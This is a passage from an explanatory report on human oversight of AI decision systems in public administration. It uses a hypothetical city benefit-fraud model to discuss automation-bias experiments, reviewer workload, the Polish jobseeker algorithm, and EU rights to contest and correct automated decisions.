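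The conditions are vague about amounts. For example, a reviewer needs "sufficient" knowledge, but the paper doesn't specify how much that is in a given setting. The city can therefore use the conditions to find what is missing from an arrangement, but not to determine when it has done enough.

### What the Dagstuhl framework adds

In the summer of 2025, researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to work on human oversight. The seminar report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), keeps all four conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops the seminar's ideas into a framework that puts more emphasis on the organisation around the reviewer.

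Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight by what the reviewer has and wants. One change in the framework is to judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A reviewer with a good screen, a quiet office and good intentions would still fail that standard if she missed the same errors as before.

The framework also breaks the reviewer's work into five questions:

- Is the right information available to her?
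- Can she pick out the parts that matter?
- Does she interpret them correctly?
- Is she able to act, given her authority, skills and willingness?
- Is the intervention feasible in the time and with the resources she has?

Splitting up "information" in this way is useful because each failure needs a different repair. Suppose a flag is wrong because the recipient reported her new working hours in March. Her letter might be in an archive that the reviewer can't open. It might be on the reviewer's screen, but in a fourth tab that nobody opens. Or the reviewer might read it and not realise that the payroll data the model used are two months older. The city would need to change access rights in the first case, the screen layout in the second, and the training in the third.

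Gaube and colleagues also distinguish layers of oversight. In real time, a reviewer corrects single outputs. At the systemic layer, someone such as a developer studies patterns across many cases and changes the model or the procedure. At the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. A reviewer can pass a problem she can't solve to another layer. Without that route, the city's reviewers might clear the same kind of wrong flag for years because nobody with access to the model hears about it.

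The group applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This suggests the exercise is worth an afternoon's work. The group tested the template only on paper, so the results don't show that organisations using it prevent more harm.

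### What happens when the advice is wrong

The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine used radiologists, who are trained to find things that others miss. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale with the help of what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

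| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs. The study compared accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone.

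Later studies found similar effects, with some variation. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. With so few readers, the experts' result could easily be luck. These false alarms are the closest medical parallel to the city's wrong flags, but an AI's misses can also mislead readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, in which the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell by 32 percentage points when the AI wrongly suggested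 that nothing was there. They also fixated on the images less.

Psychiatrists behaved differently in an older experiment. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), 220 American clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Experts had scored each drug from 0 (a poor choice) to 1 (the best). Without recommendations, the clinicians averaged 0.357. Correct recommendations raised this to 0.384, a difference that could be due to chance, while wrong ones lowered it to 0.299. The average was 0.262 when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation listing the parts of the patient's history behind it.

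The simulated system was right two times out of three and would have scored 0.667 by itself. Clinicians using it scored 0.356, almost the same as without it. They ignored most of the good advice and accepted some of the bad. Their confidence was about the same in all three conditions, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the system has misled her.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which dealt with discrimination. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They first had 528 members of the public do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they could return or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs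 of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how the people they chose had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a model that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest received them from a "fair" model that left both out. The researchers told the last two groups which kind of model they had, and warned those with the first kind that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

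The warning made no visible difference. The professionals followed both models equally, but even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Even this weak influence changed who benefited. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women over men. The fair model removed that preference, and the discriminatory model reversed it. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

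Gaudeul and colleagues call the general pattern algorithm aversion, since most participants would have earned more by following the model every time. The result is evidence against the idea that telling reviewers about a model's bias will make them correct it. But participants earned money for picking good performers, not for preventing discrimination, so the result applies more to managers who use AI than to reviewers whose job is to check it.

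Together, the experiments suggest that automation bias is only half of the problem. People accept wrong advice, but they also reject good advice, sometimes in the same session. The city therefore needs reviewers who disagree with the system when its flags are wrong, not reviewers who simply disagree more often.

None of these experiments used a large language model of the kind offices have in late 2026. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured text might make automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly. Better models may also make the bias worse. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to direct attention elsewhere when a system is nearly always right. Psychologists call the eventual result "learned carelessness".

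### The Polish advisers who could override but rarely did

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support a person received. Client advisers supervised the system and had the formal authority to change a jobseeker's category. According to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

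A low override rate doesn't prove that oversight has failed, because a very accurate system needs few corrections. But it would be surprising if three categories, assigned from a handful of facts about each person, had suited more than 99% of jobseekers. The explanations the EDPS lists have little to do with accuracy. The advisers had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override. The way the system presented its results made it hard to tell whether they suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

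The offices left the advisers' intentions intact but undermined the other three conditions. The managers' behaviour deserves the most attention because it was probably sensible from their point of view. Advisers who accepted the system's category had a ready-made justification, whereas somebody might later have to defend a decision to change it. Managers have a reason to prevent overrides as long as higher authorities ask questions only about those decisions.

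### Whether requiring oversight makes things worse

In 2022, the researcher Ben Green used failures of this kind to argue against the legal rules themselves. He had examined 41 policy documents from around the world and, as Sterz and colleagues report, found little evidence that people can do what such policies expect of them. If they can't, a rule that requires human oversight legitimises flawed systems, since officials can answer any criticism by pointing out that a person checks the results. When something goes wrong, the rule also shifts the blame to the reviewer who approved the result.

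The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who chose it.

Green's argument depends only on policies relying on reviewers without evidence, so it holds even though some reviewers do catch errors. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of workers who screened calls to an American child welfare hotline. A technical fault had caused the risk tool to display some wrong scores, and the workers were less likely to follow the tool in those cases, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Sterz and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should work out when oversight is effective before dismissing it or depending on it.

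The claim about legitimacy is also harder to prove than the claim about performance. Nobody knows how many flawed systems officials would have abandoned if they could not have promised a human check. The promise did not help the Dutch state in the SyRI case, because the court looked at how the analysts worked and found their checks insufficient, but most systems never come before a court.

The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that reviewers may be incompetent, biased or self-interested, and proposes to design oversight on that assumption. He calls this "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory, where elections and courts exist because nobody should have to take a ruler's good intentions on faith. His six principles, in the EDPS summary, are that an organisation must:

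- justify the system in a detailed report;
- rotate overseers or limit their terms;
- have several people take part in decisions;
- keep each overseer's mandate narrow;
- answer to the courts;
- publish how the oversight works and how it performed in tests.

This answers the complaint about unreliable individuals quite well, and the city could rotate its reviewers and publish its results at little cost. It works less well when everyone shares the same wrong aim. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals from the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Five such people will not necessarily correct each other. The EDPS raises the same doubt about Laux's proposal, which Laux himself describes as scaffolding that guarantees nothing.

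The EDPS's position is closer to Green's. Its checklist treats a frequent need for human intervention as a design fault. Its report on oversight rejects using reviewers as a safety net for defective algorithms and recommends public evaluation and approval before an organisation starts using a system.

Taken literally, the checklist would rule out the city's model, since 76% of its flags are wrong. But people don't need protection from a flag that only leads to a question about working hours, so the city can meet the EDPS's objection by changing what happens after a flag as well as by improving the model.

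Councillors might approve the model on the assurance that a person reviews every flag. Green's worry suggests asking them whether they would still approve it if they knew that the reviewers might catch only half of the wrong flags.

### What better reviewers would be worth to the city

The calculations so far assumed that reviewers clear nine out of ten wrong flags, which leaves 152 wrongful suspensions a year. Given the experiments, that clearance rate looks optimistic for reviewers without much support. Very experienced radiologists got 45.5% of cases right when the suggestion was wrong, so a reviewer might realistically catch only half of the wrong flags, although the tasks are very different.

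Suppose the city can either leave its reviewers as they are, catching 50% of the 1,520 wrong flags, or support them so that they catch 75%. More sceptical reviewers may also dismiss some correct flags, so suppose the supported reviewers wrongly clear 10% of the 480.

| | Catch 50% | Catch 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags cleared | 760 | 1,140 |
| Wrongful suspensions | 760 | 380 |
| Right flags wrongly cleared | 0 | 48 |
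| Right flags upheld | 480 | 432 |
| Override rate | 38% | 59% |

The improvement prevents 380 wrongful suspensions but leaves 48 more irregular cases undetected, which is about eight suspensions prevented for each additional case missed. The city would have to consider a missed irregularity about eight times as bad as a wrongful suspension to prefer the first group. That is hard to defend when a missed case usually costs some money, part of which the city may recover later, and a wrongful suspension can cause someone to lose her home.

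Better first reviews also save time. The city had planned a second reading and an hour's conversation for every flag that the first reviewer upholds. This plan fits within the city's 3,600 hours if reviewers catch nine in ten wrong flags. The group that catches half of them upholds 1,240 flags, so the plan would take 4,480 hours. The group that catches three quarters upholds 812, so the plan would take 3,624 hours, which is close enough to manage.

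A reviewer who made no mistakes would reject 76% of these flags. The better group in the table rejected 59%, so even they disagree with the model too seldom. Many managers would still find the override rates alarming, because a reviewer who rejects more than half of a system's outputs looks biased against it. Managers should know the 76% figure before commenting on how often their reviewers override.

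### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Judging before seeing the output.** People who see a system's answer first tend to notice the facts that fit it, an effect called anchoring. According to Sterz and colleagues, making people think about a case before they decide seems to reduce anchoring somewhat, but they then like the system less. The EDPS recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the output when the task isn't urgent, and mentions radiology as a field that encourages this.

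The city can follow this advice only in part, because the reviewer knows that the model flagged every file on her desk. It could hide the score and the reasons until she has written down her own view. Mixing in unflagged files would also hide which ones the model flagged, but city staff would then be reading the records of people whom nobody suspects. Telling reviewers that three out of four flags are wrong may have some of the same effect without that intrusion.

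**Training on known failures.** Both the EDPS and Sterz and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey on a simulated process control task. People who had experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training relied on it less blindly afterwards. The mammography experiment, by contrast, began with ten correct suggestions in a row. An office does much the same when it introduces a system with a demonstration in which everything works.

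The training should use real mistakes, because general warnings appear to do little. The professionals who knew that their model was discriminatory followed it as much as others followed the fair one. The city could collect 30 wrong flags from its test on past cases, mix them with some correct ones for new reviewers to work through, and then show the reviewers what they missed. Evidence on training is mixed, so it makes sense to try this with a few reviewers first.

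Reviewers' skills also fade. Gaube and colleagues describe a dilemma in which using AI erodes the expertise people need to oversee it, because they get less practice and feedback. A reviewer who has only confirmed or rejected flags for years may forget how to assess a benefit file from scratch. Regular work on ordinary cases without the model would preserve that ability, but it would take up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

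**Workload limits.** Hardly anyone disputes that reviewers need time, and the Polish case shows what happens without it, but there is no good estimate of how much they need. The figure depends on the task, because confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver broke the law. The city can find this figure by timing careful reviews of difficult files, and then cap the number of files per day. An average across all files would be misleading, since the flags that most need an override probably take the longest to review.

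Reviewers can get bored even when they have enough time. To keep screeners alert, airport security uses software that inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screeners whether they found them. The EDPS recommends similar exercises for other reviewers. These exercises suit jobs in which errors are rare, so the city needs them less, because three in four of its flags are wrong.

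Many offices require reviewers to explain every override in writing, but not approvals. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who lack a ready explanation may then let a doubtful output stand. The city could instead ask the reviewer for two sentences explaining her decision, whether she upholds the flag or clears it. That would also protect her in a later inquiry by showing what she had considered.

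Managers need rules as well. The city could forbid targets for suspensions. In Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, performance targets also pushed staff to process debts without proper review. The city could require a manager who reverses a reviewer's decision to read the file and sign the reversal. It could also state in writing that nobody will suffer for overriding a flag in good faith, even if the flag turns out to have been right. The evidence for these measures comes from cases and interviews, and none of the experiments described here compared protected reviewers with unprotected ones. But the Polish managers' bans justify adopting the measures without waiting for a trial.

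Clear criteria would help reviewers who want to do the job well. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for more guidance on when to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of that study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that people are more likely to have the right intentions when they find their job meaningful. A reviewer who learns that a recipient kept her flat because of an override has more reason to read the next file carefully than one who only sees the queue get shorter.

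The evidence is most contradictory on explanations. The EDPS cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced overreliance, and a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which they increased it. It also cites the antidepressant experiment to warn that simple explanations can make people trust wrong advice.

That experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Clinicians scored 0.262 with wrong advice and the simple explanation, clearly worse than the 0.357 they scored alone. But they scored 0.298 with wrong advice and no explanation, and the margins of error around the two wrong-advice scores overlap widely. The wrong advice may account for most of the drop. Jacobs and colleagues do show that explanations failed to protect clinicians from it.

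An explanation probably helps when the reviewer can check it against something other than the model. "Working hours: high importance" identifies what influenced the score but gives the city's reviewer nothing to verify. With "Payroll shows 30 hours a week since March, the benefit file shows 20", she has two records and a date to check. If she then finds the recipient's letter of 4 March reporting the change, she can clear the flag without having to understand the model.

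## Letting affected people contest an output

Even well-supported reviewers miss some wrong flags, often because the file lacks the fact that would show the flag is wrong. The recipient whose working hours changed in March knows that she wrote to the city about it. If the city tells her why it stopped her benefit and gives her someone to call, she may need only ten minutes to correct an error that two reviewers missed.

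An output is contestable if the person affected can challenge it and have the challenge heard by someone who can change it. This differs from explaining the output, which tells the person why the system produced it, and from reviewing it, which an official does without being asked. Suppose the city writes to the recipient that payroll records show she works 30 hours a week and that a second official has confirmed the suspension. She has an explanation and a review, but she can't contest the suspension if nobody has to read her reply.

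### How much of the right to spell out

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, alongside rules for systems as a whole. They build on due process, the principle that people should get a fair hearing when an authority takes something important from them. They compare existing schemes on two points. The first is whether a scheme sets details such as time limits and forms in advance, or grants a right to contest and leaves the details to others. The second is whether it covers only procedure or also specifies the grounds on which a person is entitled to win.

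The GDPR grants a right "to contest the decision" but gives little detail about how. The American Fair Credit Billing Act is far more specific, so someone disputing a credit card charge knows more about what will happen next than someone contesting an automated refusal in Europe. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, and it can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime.

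Detailed rules work best for a single kind of decision. A law that covers both parking permits and benefits can hardly set the same deadline for both, which is an argument for a general right to contest. But under a general right, the organisation that made the decision usually fills in the details. The city can reduce that problem by publishing a procedure for each kind of decision before anyone needs it.

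*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons and colleagues, 2021) draws on 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics to set out what a procedure for contesting decisions should contain. It first needs rules on what people can contest, who may do so, who answers for the decision and what kind of review is available. The affected person then needs notice of the decision and of the right to contest it, an explanation, a way to lodge the challenge, and a review that ends in a new decision. No submission described how a person would lodge a challenge. Most submissions came from academics and companies, so the people most likely to need the procedure had little say in it.

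A procedure that starts after the decision is too late to influence which records the model uses. Alfrink (2024), a design researcher at Delft, has worked on making AI contestable by design. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises the framework he developed with colleagues. It combines technical features, such as a way to request human review, with practices, such as involving affected groups during development. The article adds that contestation depends on the culture of the organisation that uses the system. For the city, adding a "dispute this" button to the benefits portal is easy. Inviting debt advisers to challenge the fraud indicators before launch takes weeks, but it could remove a bad indicator before it harms anyone.

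Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, identifies five ways in which a challenge can fail:

- the person doesn't know why the decision went against her;
- she has an explanation but no evidence with which to test it;
- she has evidence but nowhere to take it;
- someone will hear her, but without any standard for when she should win;
- she wins and nothing changes.

Stewart thinks research and regulation concentrate on the first of these. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 has some explanation, but can't tell whether the score is right. Stewart proposes letting people submit modified inputs and see whether the result changes, without showing them how the model works inside. The recipient's adviser could change the outdated 20 hours in her benefit file to 30 and see whether the flag disappears.

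The city might object, as the Dutch state did over SyRI, that people would learn to avoid detection. That worry is weaker when the model relies on payroll records, which recipients can't edit. Stewart also proposes that licensed representatives run the tests in high-risk fields.

### From notice to reply

Suppose the city also uses software to decide on parking permits. If a resident is wrongly refused a permit, she pays for street parking for a few weeks, and the city can refund her. Wrongly suspending someone's benefit is more serious because she may lose her flat. No law prescribes the arrangements below, but they show how the same sequence of steps can have quite different requirements in the two cases.

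| Step | Refused parking permit | Suspended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A line in the refusal letter | A letter before the payment stops, then a call if there is no reply |
| Reasons | The rule and the record behind the refusal | The conflicting records, their dates, and what would have changed the result |
| Grounds | A wrong record or a misapplied rule | The same, plus personal circumstances, discrimination and the use of the model itself |
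| Help | A phone line | An interpreter and a free adviser who may act for the recipient |
| Reviewer | A colleague who did not handle the file | Someone outside the fraud team, then a tribunal |
| Meanwhile | The refusal stands | Payments continue |
| City's deadline | Six weeks | Ten working days |
| Reply | A short letter | An answer to each point, with the route to a further appeal |

Notice has to cover the decision, AI's part in it and the right to object. The permit applicant is waiting for an answer and will read the letter, but the benefit recipient isn't expecting a letter and may struggle with official language or avoid opening envelopes from the city. Reaching her takes more effort and has to happen before the rent is due.

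The reasons given for an output should let the affected person spot a mistake. "You already hold a permit for this address" is enough for the resident, who can see at once whether it is true. The recipient needs to see both records, because the error is a discrepancy between them.

In many of the submissions that Lyons and colleagues read, the submitters wanted people to be able to challenge the system's design and its effects on whole groups, as well as its output. That seems excessive for a permit, where correcting the record normally settles the matter. But a recipient who could lose her income should be able to argue that the model treats people born abroad worse, or that the city had no right to combine the records.

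She can rarely prove such things herself, so *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* puts the burden of proof on the organisation that operates the system. Letters from Australia's Robodebt scheme instead pressed people to prove they did not owe a debt, although the law required the government to prove they did. The city should have to show an irregularity and shouldn't treat an unanswered letter as proof of one.

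Helping people contest an output costs money, and for a permit a phone line is probably enough. People on benefits often have less time, money and confidence than other residents, and those who most need to object may be the least able to. An adviser who can act for benefit recipients matters more than a well-written leaflet.

The choice of reviewer is more controversial. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that a human must have the final say on a contested automated decision. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, however, warns that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This is a serious objection to reviewing the same file again, but it is weaker when the person provides information the model never had, as in the letter of 4 March. The reviewer should therefore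 read what the recipient has sent before she looks at the score.

For the permit, software could check the corrected record immediately and pass the case to a person if the resident is still unhappy. For the benefit, an internal reviewer can reverse the suspension the same day, but she works for the city. The recipient therefore also needs access to an independent tribunal, even though it will be slower.

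The recipient probably cares most about whether the decision takes effect during the review. If her payments stop and the review takes six weeks, she goes without rent money for that time, however good the review is. Continuing payments unless the evidence for stopping them is already strong avoids this, but it also gives people with a weak case a reason to object.

Missing a deadline should have a consequence. If the city stops a payment under that exception and then misses its ten-day deadline, the payment should resume automatically, so that the recipient doesn't go without money because the office has a backlog. People should, by contrast, have more time to object when the stakes are higher. Three months would be reasonable for the benefit, since some recipients will first hear about the problem from their landlord.

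The reply should address the letter of 4 March, either by accepting it or by explaining why it does not change the decision. A reply that only confirms the decision gives the recipient no reasoning to challenge at the tribunal.

### European rights and their gaps

Article 22(3) of the GDPR is the closest thing in EU law to a general right to contest, but it covers only solely automated decisions that rest on a contract or on consent. The city would need a law to authorise solely automated decisions, so its recipients would depend on that law's safeguards.

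Article 22 no longer applies once a reviewer is genuinely involved in a decision, so a person whose file got a quick but real human check may have fewer rights to contest the result than someone whose file got none. Levitina adds that an organisation may read the rule narrowly and, because a human took part, never tell people that the decision was partly automated. Those people then have no way of noticing that the human's role was nominal.

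She also points out that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for the person who intervenes. Someone who contests a decision has to accept whichever reviewer the organisation provides. The GDPR gives organisations a month to answer requests, which they can extend by two months in complex cases. That is tolerable for a parking permit but too slow when someone's rent depends on the decision. Article 22(3) doesn't expressly suspend the decision while it is being contested.

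The European Commission's proposal to rewrite Article 22 may not be adopted. *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reports that member states dropped the change from a draft compromise text in early 2026.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that Article 22 does not. It applies even when a human made the decision, as long as the deployer based it on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

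*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes this provision as an extension of the right to contest. That reading is generous, because the provision grants only an explanation, without a reviewer, a deadline for a new decision or a right to have anything changed. In practice, the recipient would use the explanation in an ordinary appeal under national administrative law, which usually lets people challenge a benefit decision regardless of how the authority reached it. A job applicant rejected by a private employer often has no such appeal.

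It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is outside the chapter that the legislators postponed. But that chapter includes the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, which apply only from 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that until then no system is legally high-risk and nobody can ask for an explanation. The city would do better to answer such requests now than to make that argument to someone who has lost her benefit.

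Under Article 85, as consolidated in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't have to be affected. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, so it can investigate the city's model without looking at the recipient's payment.

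A complaint to a data protection authority gives an affected person stronger rights than a complaint under Article 85 of the AI Act. The GDPR entitles them to go to court if the authority doesn't handle the complaint, or doesn't report on its progress or outcome within three months. Some countries may still lack an authority to receive Article 85 complaints. The Future of Privacy Forum found that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for certain AI systems.

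### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The leading case on reasons began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a contract for €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked how the agency had reached that result, and the data protection authority ordered it to tell her. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had.

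The agency had told her, essentially, that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal of a €10 contract. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so because it thought the agency had already explained enough.

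CK challenged that refusal in another court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used about her, its mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The Austrian court then asked the EU Court of Justice how much of this disclosure EU law required.

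In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU reasoned that the purpose of an explanation is to let people give their view on an automated decision and contest it effectively. They are therefore entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A general description of how the system works would not be enough, because it would not account for CK's two contradictory results. If the real assessment differed from the score she had received, the agency had to explain the difference.

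The agency could not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also could not argue that the calculation was too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The city could likewise tell a benefit recipient, "If your benefit file had shown 30 hours a week, the model would not have flagged you." The recipient would then know which record to dispute.

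Lyons and colleagues report a concern that such an explanation is unlikely to contain enough information to contest a decision in court. Its usefulness also depends on the organisation choosing the right comparison. If the model flagged the recipient partly because she was born abroad, the organisation could give her a truthful explanation about her working hours that leaves this out. A separate part of the GDPR's right of access lets people see their personal data and check that it is correct, whether or not the decision was automated.

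The Court held that an organisation that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies when the information includes other people's data, as the expert's list of scores would. The Court also found that an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country can't decide the result of that weighing in advance.

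The city's contract should therefore require the software company to supply this material. Otherwise, the city could be obliged to give an authority information that it doesn't have.

This arrangement is better for CK than a flat refusal, but she may end up relying on an official to understand a formula she never sees. She also waited more than five years between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the Court's answer, which still left the Austrian court to decide what she should receive. Few people would pursue a €10 contract for that long, and someone who depends on a benefit could not wait that long for it.

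### How few people contest, and how often they win

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. KFF, a health policy organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover about half of the people on Medicare. In 2023, insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment under these plans. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of those appealed. People who bought plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims that year, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials they reconsidered.

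These figures don't show how many of the denials involved AI. Patients' families have sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it cut off treatment using an algorithm that predicts how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. The figures are therefore evidence of how people respond to a refusal from a large organisation. People might be even less likely to object when a machine is involved. Lyons and colleagues note that people often regard technology as more objective than humans, so it may not occur to them that the decision is wrong.

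The few people who appeal are not a random sample. Doctors probably help with the strongest cases, so 82% is not a reliable estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong. The 88% who did not appeal were not necessarily content with the result.

Stewart's study of 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, from 19 countries, has a similar problem. Among the cases that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 (93%), while those who obtained none won 1 of 11 (9%). Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and doesn't show that access causes success. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and in borderline ones recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system. This adds to the problem because people with a strong case can make such claims more easily.

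Evidence was also not always enough to win. In six cases against online platforms, the claimants had full access to the evidence but lost because American law shields platforms from liability.

With supported reviewers, the city wrongly suspends the benefits of 380 people a year. If 10% of them (38 people) object and 80% of those succeed, about 30 people get their money back and the other 350 do not. Doubling the share who object would restore benefits to about 30 more people, whereas deciding all 38 objections correctly would restore them to only about 8 more. The city should therefore focus on making it easier to object, for example by enclosing a pre-filled form that people only have to tick and sign.

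The share of objections that succeed is a poor guide to how often the reviewers are wrong, because it also depends on how many rightly suspended people object. The city also rightly suspends 432 people. If 10% of them object and all lose, the city receives about 81 objections in total and reverses 37%. If only 2% object, it receives about 47 and reverses 65%, even though the reviewers made the same mistakes.

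### Complaining together

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that individual challenges can help an agency discover systemic errors. This works only if someone compares the challenges. An official who handles 30 successful objections one by one may restore 30 payments without noticing that the same outdated payroll data caused a dozen of the errors.

Some faults are almost impossible to detect from a single case. A recipient born abroad can show that she was wrongly flagged, but not that people born abroad are almost six times as likely to be wrongly flagged. A job applicant whom the software ranked too low may never learn that there was anything to contest.

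Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a faulty system can stay in use for years despite successful appeals. For four years, the government used an automated system that matched welfare payments to tax returns and raised debts against recipients. An appeals tribunal overturned some of the debts for reasons that applied to the whole scheme, but the government kept using it, and many people never contested their letters. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund people only after a class action. Lyons and colleagues also cite evidence from the AI Now Institute that governments have pointed to the existence of appeals as a reason not to reform a system.

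A collective complaint can help people who would never object themselves. Suppose 120 of the city's 380 wrongful suspensions come from payroll data that arrive two months late. If those people object individually at the usual rate, about 10 of them get their money back, while one complaint that establishes the fault could help all 120. A collective complaint also spreads the cost of a lawyer and an expert, and it brings the cases together, which makes a pattern easier to see. The Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (2023) recommends that states consider collective redress because AI systems usually affect many people at once. It reports that the few existing cases had taken years to reach a first decision and suggests that many more harms go unreported.

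EU law supports collective complaints only in part. Under the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, and member states may let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. An EU directive on representative actions lets approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers, but a city is not normally acting as a business when it pays benefits. Any organisation can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, but such a complaint can't secure anyone a payment.

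There are good reasons to be cautious about class actions. Some people affected by late payroll data may also have a genuine irregularity, so proving the common fault doesn't settle what each person is owed. Class actions are also slow, and a campaigning organisation may want a landmark judgment when the recipient wants her rent money by Friday. A settlement that binds everyone who didn't opt out may bind people who never read the notice, who are likely to be the same people who didn't object in the first place.

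Most of these objections concern collective complaints that replace individual ones. The city could accept complaints about a shared cause from tenants' groups and advice centres, resume every payment that depends on the disputed data while it investigates, and then decide each person's entitlement separately. A recipient who doesn't want to wait for the group would keep her own right to object.

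## Correcting outputs and undoing their effects

After an objection succeeds, officials still have to undo the effects of the original decision. Once the city accepts the recipient's letter of 4 March, an official has to restart her benefit, pay what she missed and clear the fraud flag from other departments' files. Someone also has to fix the payroll data, or the model may flag her again next year.

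An output is corrigible if people can override, reverse or repair both the output and its effects. This requires four abilities, which EU law covers unevenly.

| Ability | What the city needs | Closest EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Override the output before it takes effect | A hold on each suspension until a reviewer decides | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) |
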